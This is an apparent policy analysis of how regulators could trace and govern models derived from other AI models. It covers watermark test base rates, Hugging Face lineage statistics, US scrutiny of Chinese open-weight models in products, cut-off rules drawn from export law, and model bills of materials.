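Suppose a regulator tests 2 million public models for descent from P, and 100 of them really are derivatives. A test that detects 95 per cent of derivatives and has a 1 per cent false positive rate will find 95 of the 100. It will also flag about 20,000 of the 1,999,900 innocent models. The share of flagged models that really descend from P is

(100 × 0.95) / (100 × 0.95 + 1,999,900 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005

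or about one in 200.

| False positive rate | Innocent models flagged | Share of flagged models that are derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 2,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 in a million | About 2 | 98% |

The table assumes that detection stays at 95 per cent, but real tests miss more derivatives as the threshold gets stricter. Comparisons of weights can easily reach a false-positive rate of one in a million. The test by Chang and colleagues, as they ran it, can't go below one in 1,000 because it uses 999 decoy keys. To reach one in a million, it would need 999,999 decoy keys, and the teacher would have to generate 512 answers for each, or about 512 million in total.

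The same test is far more useful when investigators already suspect a particular model. If account records suggest a 50 per cent chance that the second firm trained S on P's answers, a positive result from the 1 per cent test raises the probability to about 99 per cent. Investigators should therefore check account records first and then test the models they identify, because starting with all public models would produce too many false leads.

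A small p-value is evidence only against chance as the explanation. If S's maker unknowingly trained on web pages full of P's answers, S really does carry the watermark, and repeated tests will keep detecting it. The accuser needs separate evidence against this possibility, such as evidence that S learned from answers that P's developer sent only to the false accounts.

The standard of proof should depend on the consequences of a mistake. A site could label a model "possibly derived from P" using a test with a false positive rate of one in a million across all models, or a weaker test on a few suspected models, provided it asks the maker first and corrects errors quickly. If it used the 1 per cent test alone, about 199 in 200 labels would be wrong.

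A fine requires more evidence, because the maker loses money and may be a hobbyist who can't afford an expert. The regulator should have a strong result from a test that the maker's own expert can repeat, and evidence that rules out accidental training on public text. If the fine is for using false accounts, the regulator must also show who controlled them.

Sanctions can cut a company off from chips and banks. Account records may be enough evidence if the offence is extraction. But if the government restricts a model because it descends from another model, a watermark test should be only one part of the case, and the company should be able to respond with its training logs. The company can't check the test result without the watermark key.

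## How far a rule would reach among open-weight models

A regulator who can prove that one model came from another still has to decide how many such links a rule should cover. Hugging Face held nearly 3.3 million models in late November 2026. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report, gives 2.43 million at the start of the year and 2.96 million seven months later, so people were adding about 2,500 a day. Of the 2.96 million, 85.6 per cent had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent, about 44,000 models, accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads.

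### Families on Hugging Face

For their study of permissive labels, Jewitt and colleagues examined 1.92 million models and found a base model listed for only 29.6 per cent. The rest include both original models and derivatives whose makers didn't list a base model, and the count can't show how many there are of each.

When a model's parent field is empty, the parent's name sometimes appears elsewhere on the page. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that searched descriptions for model names. The program found the right parent for 54.3 per cent of 2,055 known derivatives whose parent field the benchmark's makers had removed. It would probably do worse on models whose makers never filled in the field, since those makers may have written less elsewhere too.

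People who try to trace a model by hand have the same trouble. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40 per cent of model publishers and 45.3 per cent of developers who build software with models named undocumented base models as an obstacle. Both groups rely on metadata and reputation rather than technical inspection to check which base model was used, although comparing the weights would usually give the answer.

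Alibaba's Qwen models have the largest family of derivatives, but estimates of its size vary. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model that tags Qwen. By August its figure was 151,448, with another 180 to 210 added each day, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research. That same month Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, as Fortune (2026) reported. Lawmakers would have to specify which models count as Qwen derivatives before anyone could estimate the cost of a duty on all of them.

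Most model families are shallow. Laufer and colleagues describe one that began with an IBM Granite model and had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of the base model's 18 direct children had children of their own. They also counted fine-tuning links across the whole site, excluding adapters, merges and quantised copies. These counts show how far each fine-tune is from its oldest recorded ancestor.

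| Fine-tuning steps from the oldest recorded ancestor | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 150,150 | 78.6% |
| Two | 29,957 | 15.7% |
| Three or more | 10,965 | 5.7% |

A few model families span nearly 40 generations. The true chains are probably longer than recorded, because a single missing name makes one chain appear as two shorter ones.

Merged models are much rarer than other derivatives, which limits how much they complicate a rule's reach. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that they made up 1.3 per cent of downloads among popular models in 2025, compared with 12.2 per cent for quantised models. But each merge joins two families, and a rule that passed on duties from every parent would give the merged model the duties of both. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging became common, nearly every model on Hugging Face might belong to one connected family.

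A regulator could reach many of these models without dealing with each maker separately. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* shows that fine-tunes with more than five downloads are increasingly based on models from five developers: Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. If those three groups labelled every file with its parent model, the labels would reach more users than a duty on hundreds of thousands of hobbyists would.

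### Chinese models in American products

Many derivatives never appear on a public site. In April 2026 two House committees began asking three American companies about their use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation covered where the models came from, how their developers had trained them, and whether unauthorised distillation might have been involved, according to the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

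The committees published their findings on 20 November. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in uses that it called non-trivial, meaning that they cost at least $5,000 to run.
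- Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model.

The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese open-weight models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid carriers to remove, but says finding a model's derivatives is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment". IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains that spending figures are a poor guide to how much Airbnb and DoorDash use the models, because neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had an agreement with one.

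The evidence supports a narrower claim than the comparison with Huawei suggests. All three companies knew which models they were running and could tell the committees when asked, and Airbnb could even give the number of exchanges a day, but customers and other outsiders had no way to tell. Some models are also harder to replace than others. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses almost immediately. The committees describe the three companies as illustrations, so their cases don't show how common such derivatives are.

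*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which lists the components in an AI product. The committees would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban on federal contract work would allow narrow waivers.

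### Bans by origin

The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer, from its systems. It also restricts contractors' use of that AI on defence work. The ban extends to successors, but it depends on who developed a model and does not expressly mention models that other people fine-tune or distil.

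The ban plainly covers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, which DeepSeek built on Meta's weights. It is less clear whether the ban covers R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity, an American search company, trained further to answer questions censored in China and released in February 2025. Its weights come from DeepSeek, but Perplexity could say that it developed the model. The word "successor" more naturally means DeepSeek's own next version of R1, but a lawyer might argue that it includes R1 1776, so a cautious contractor will avoid that model as well.

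State bans are even narrower. In early 2025, Texas and New York barred DeepSeek's app from government devices, but an agency that downloads R1's weights and runs them on its own server has not installed the app.

A ban on Chinese models that also covered their derivatives would exclude many American releases. According to Wallstreetcn, most open models with more than 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantised or otherwise adapted from Chinese ones. Many came from AMD and Nvidia, which adapt models to run well on their chips. In September Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) noted that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

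Whether such a ban should cover derivatives depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to keep customers' data from reaching China, a Qwen derivative on an American server poses little risk. The House committees acknowledge that hosting models in the United States substantially reduces that risk. But if the ban is meant to guard against backdoors, AMD's converted copy is as suspect as the original, and a fine-tune may be too. Cursor did about three-quarters of the training for Composer 2, and only an inspection would show whether a flaw in Moonshot's base model had survived.

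### Where a chain could end

A rule that passes duties to derivatives needs a point at which it stops. Export law offers several, and each works differently for models.

The simplest way to set a rule's reach is to count generations, as the foreign direct product rule does. A one-generation rule for models, counted from the oldest recorded ancestor, would cover 78.6 per cent of the fine-tunes in the table above, and a two-generation rule would cover 94.3 per cent. But someone could escape a one-generation rule by fine-tuning a model for a few minutes, publishing the result, and starting the real work from that. To prevent this, officials would have to define which steps are too trivial to count as a generation.

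Another approach is to set a minimum share, like export law's limits of 25 and 10 per cent for controlled US content. This suits merges quite well. If people repeatedly average a model in equal parts with unrelated ones, the original's share after n merges is

(1/2)ⁿ

which gives 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 per cent. The chain would end at the second merge under a 25 per cent limit and at the fourth under the stricter 10 per cent limit. For fine-tunes a share of the weights is useless, since every weight in F started as one of S's, and the same would be true after 40 generations.

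For distillation, a rule's reach depends on whether the drafters measure P's share of all the text used to train S or only of the text used in the last stage. Suppose the second firm trained S on 4 billion tokens of P's answers, starting from a base model trained on 18 trillion tokens. P's answers are then about 0.02 per cent of all the text, but they may be all the text in the last stage. A limit based on the first figure would exempt practically every distiller. A limit based on the second would be easy to avoid, because the firm could mix in 12 billion tokens of other text and bring P's share down to 25 per cent.

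A rule could also set a minimum capability, much as the direct product rule covers only listed kinds of goods. A regulator might reasonably exempt the smallest model distilled from R1, which was far weaker at mathematics than the larger ones. Someone would have to test each model. An exemption should not automatically extend to models derived from the exempt one, because a developer can make a weak model much stronger by training it on better data.

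What the maker knew matters more to hobbyists than any of these. A rule that covered only makers who knew about P would spare the person who made F, but it would also give people a reason not to ask. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A company with a compliance department can apply that test, but it is vague for a hobbyist choosing a base model. A public notice on S's page would make the test clearer, since anyone who downloaded S after the notice appeared would know about P.

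Lawmakers could exempt small makers by counting downloads. Exempting models with fewer than 200 downloads would leave about 426,000 of the 2.96 million covered. Covering only the most popular 1.5 per cent would leave about 44,000, which account for nearly all downloads. That cut-off would suit a rule about telling users what they are running, but not a rule about models that can plan an attack, because a single download by the wrong person may be enough. A research exemption has a similar weakness once the researchers publish the weights, so it would make more sense to exempt only experiments that stay in the laboratory.

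The rule cannot simply copy export law's exclusion for published items. Almost everything on Hugging Face is public, so the exclusion would stop obligations at the first link in nearly every chain of derived models there.

### Who would owe what

The invented family shows how differently the rules would work. The table assumes that:

- P's developer is a large American company that used more than 10^26 operations;
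- the second firm is Chinese, collected P's answers through false accounts, and built S on a base model of its own that took 3.5 × 10^24 operations;
- it published S under Apache 2.0, and people in the EU can use it.

| Rule | P's developer | Second firm, for S | Hobbyist, for F | Second hobbyist, for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent-based duties with no cut-off | All of P's duties | The same duties | The same duties | The same duties |
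| The 2025 export rule on weights, if it were in force | Licence to export P's weights | None | None | None |
| The EU's AI Act and the one-third test | Full duties for systemic risk | Copyright policy and summary of training data | None | None |
| California's and New York's compute laws | Publish a risk framework, report incidents | None | None | None |
| H.R. 8283, if it became law | None | Possible sanctions | None | None |
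| Licences and terms of service | None beyond its own contracts | Possible damages for breaking P's terms | Licence text and notices | The same, plus the unrelated model's terms |
| A federal ban on Chinese-developed models | None | Cannot supply S for federal work | Unclear | Unclear |

The rules differ most in how they treat S. It is too small to be covered by the American compute laws, but under H.R. 8283 its maker could lose access to American banks and chips. If the second firm had collected P's answers with permission, it would no longer risk sanctions or damages, but the EU duties and the duties based on descent would stay the same.

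Suppose S turns out to be able to write working attacks on software. Only descent-based duties would have required the second firm to test for that ability. The European Commission could designate S as a systemic-risk model once it found out, and the other entries would not change.

The hobbyists who made F and M owe very little under existing rules, and what they do owe comes from the Apache 2.0 license. If duties followed descent with no cut-off, both would owe what a frontier developer owes, which hardly anyone would defend. Supporters of descent-based duties can avoid this by passing on only some of them. For example, a rule could require S's maker to name P and require F's maker only to name S, which would take one line of text.

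### Costs and hidden parents

If each new Qwen derivative needed an hour of safety checks, their makers would together spend about 200 hours a day on them. If a regulator spent an hour reviewing each one instead, it would need about 25 full-time reviewers for Qwen derivatives and more than 300 for all uploads to Hugging Face. A regulator is unlikely to hire 300 people to review uploads that include role-playing chatbots and converted file formats, so most checks would have to be automatic.

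A heavier duty also gives people a reason to hide the parent. Today a hobbyist who names Qwen gains a little, because people searching for Qwen models will find his. Let b be that benefit, c the cost of the duties that come with naming a parent, f the fine for hiding one, and q the chance that someone catches him. He does better by naming the parent if

b + qf > c

If naming the model his was built from is worth $20 to a developer, the duties cost $500 and the fine is $1,000, he has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of getting caught is above 48 per cent. If the only duty is to write down the name, complying costs him almost nothing, and he has a reason to be honest even without a fine.

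Comparing weights can make it close to certain that a fine-tuned model will be traced to its base model, provided that somebody runs the comparison. The chance of tracing a distilled model to its teacher is much lower. A burdensome duty would therefore push distillers to hide their teachers more than it would push fine-tuners to hide their base models.

Honest disclosure can hurt a company, as it did in South Korea's national AI contest. The science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud over encoder weights that the company had described in its own technical report. The ministry had good reason to enforce its rule, but other contestants could have concluded that a vaguer report is safer. If developers on Hugging Face named fewer parent models, it would be harder to warn people about a flaw in a popular base model. Researchers would also lose much of the data used in studies like that of Laufer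 and colleagues, which covers only the relationships that developers chose to record.

Some model makers would leave Hugging Face rather than follow its rules. A hobbyist, for example, can upload a model to ModelScope, a site that Alibaba started, or share the file directly.

### What hosting platforms could record

Software companies faced a similar problem in December 2021, when security researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs. Many companies did not know whether they were using it. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components that a company can search for a faulty one. For an AI model, the list would include its base model, any teacher model it was distilled from, its datasets and its licence. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software lists, already have fields for AI models.

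Hugging Face's present records would fill few of those fields. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* reports that over half of the licence and reuse-method entries are empty, and treats this as a critical barrier to AI bills of materials. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had no model card, the page where a maker describes a model. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards whose wording suggests a program wrote them.

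Laufer and colleagues take the automatic text as a sign that makers put less effort into documentation. For recording descent, though, automation is an advantage, because training software knows which model it loaded and can write the name without the hobbyist doing anything. A host could build on that:

1. Require each uploader to name a parent, or to state that there is none or that it is unknown.
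2. Compare the new weights with those of popular models that have the same layout, and ask the uploader about any match that contradicts the answer.
3. Link each model's record to its parent's record instead of copying the text, so that a correction to S also appears on F and M.
4. Send a warning to the makers of every recorded descendant when someone finds a serious flaw.

The second step is manageable. If Hugging Face compared 2,500 uploads a day with 500 popular models, it would make 1.25 million comparisons a day. At a false positive rate of one in a billion, it would wrongly question an uploader about once every two years, which would do far less harm than wrongly fining one.

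F's maker would learn from such a registry about a backdoor in S. He would learn about P only if the second firm had named P or somebody had proved the connection. Software can record which weights it loaded, but a file of 800,000 answers may not show which model wrote them, and few makers list their training data.

A registry would also miss products like Airbnb's assistant, because the company has no reason to upload the weights. Buyers of such products can ask for a bill of materials in the contract. The federal government could demand one from every supplier, and suppliers could then give the same list to other customers at little extra cost. But a supplier that built on S could truthfully list S and leave the field for S's teacher blank.
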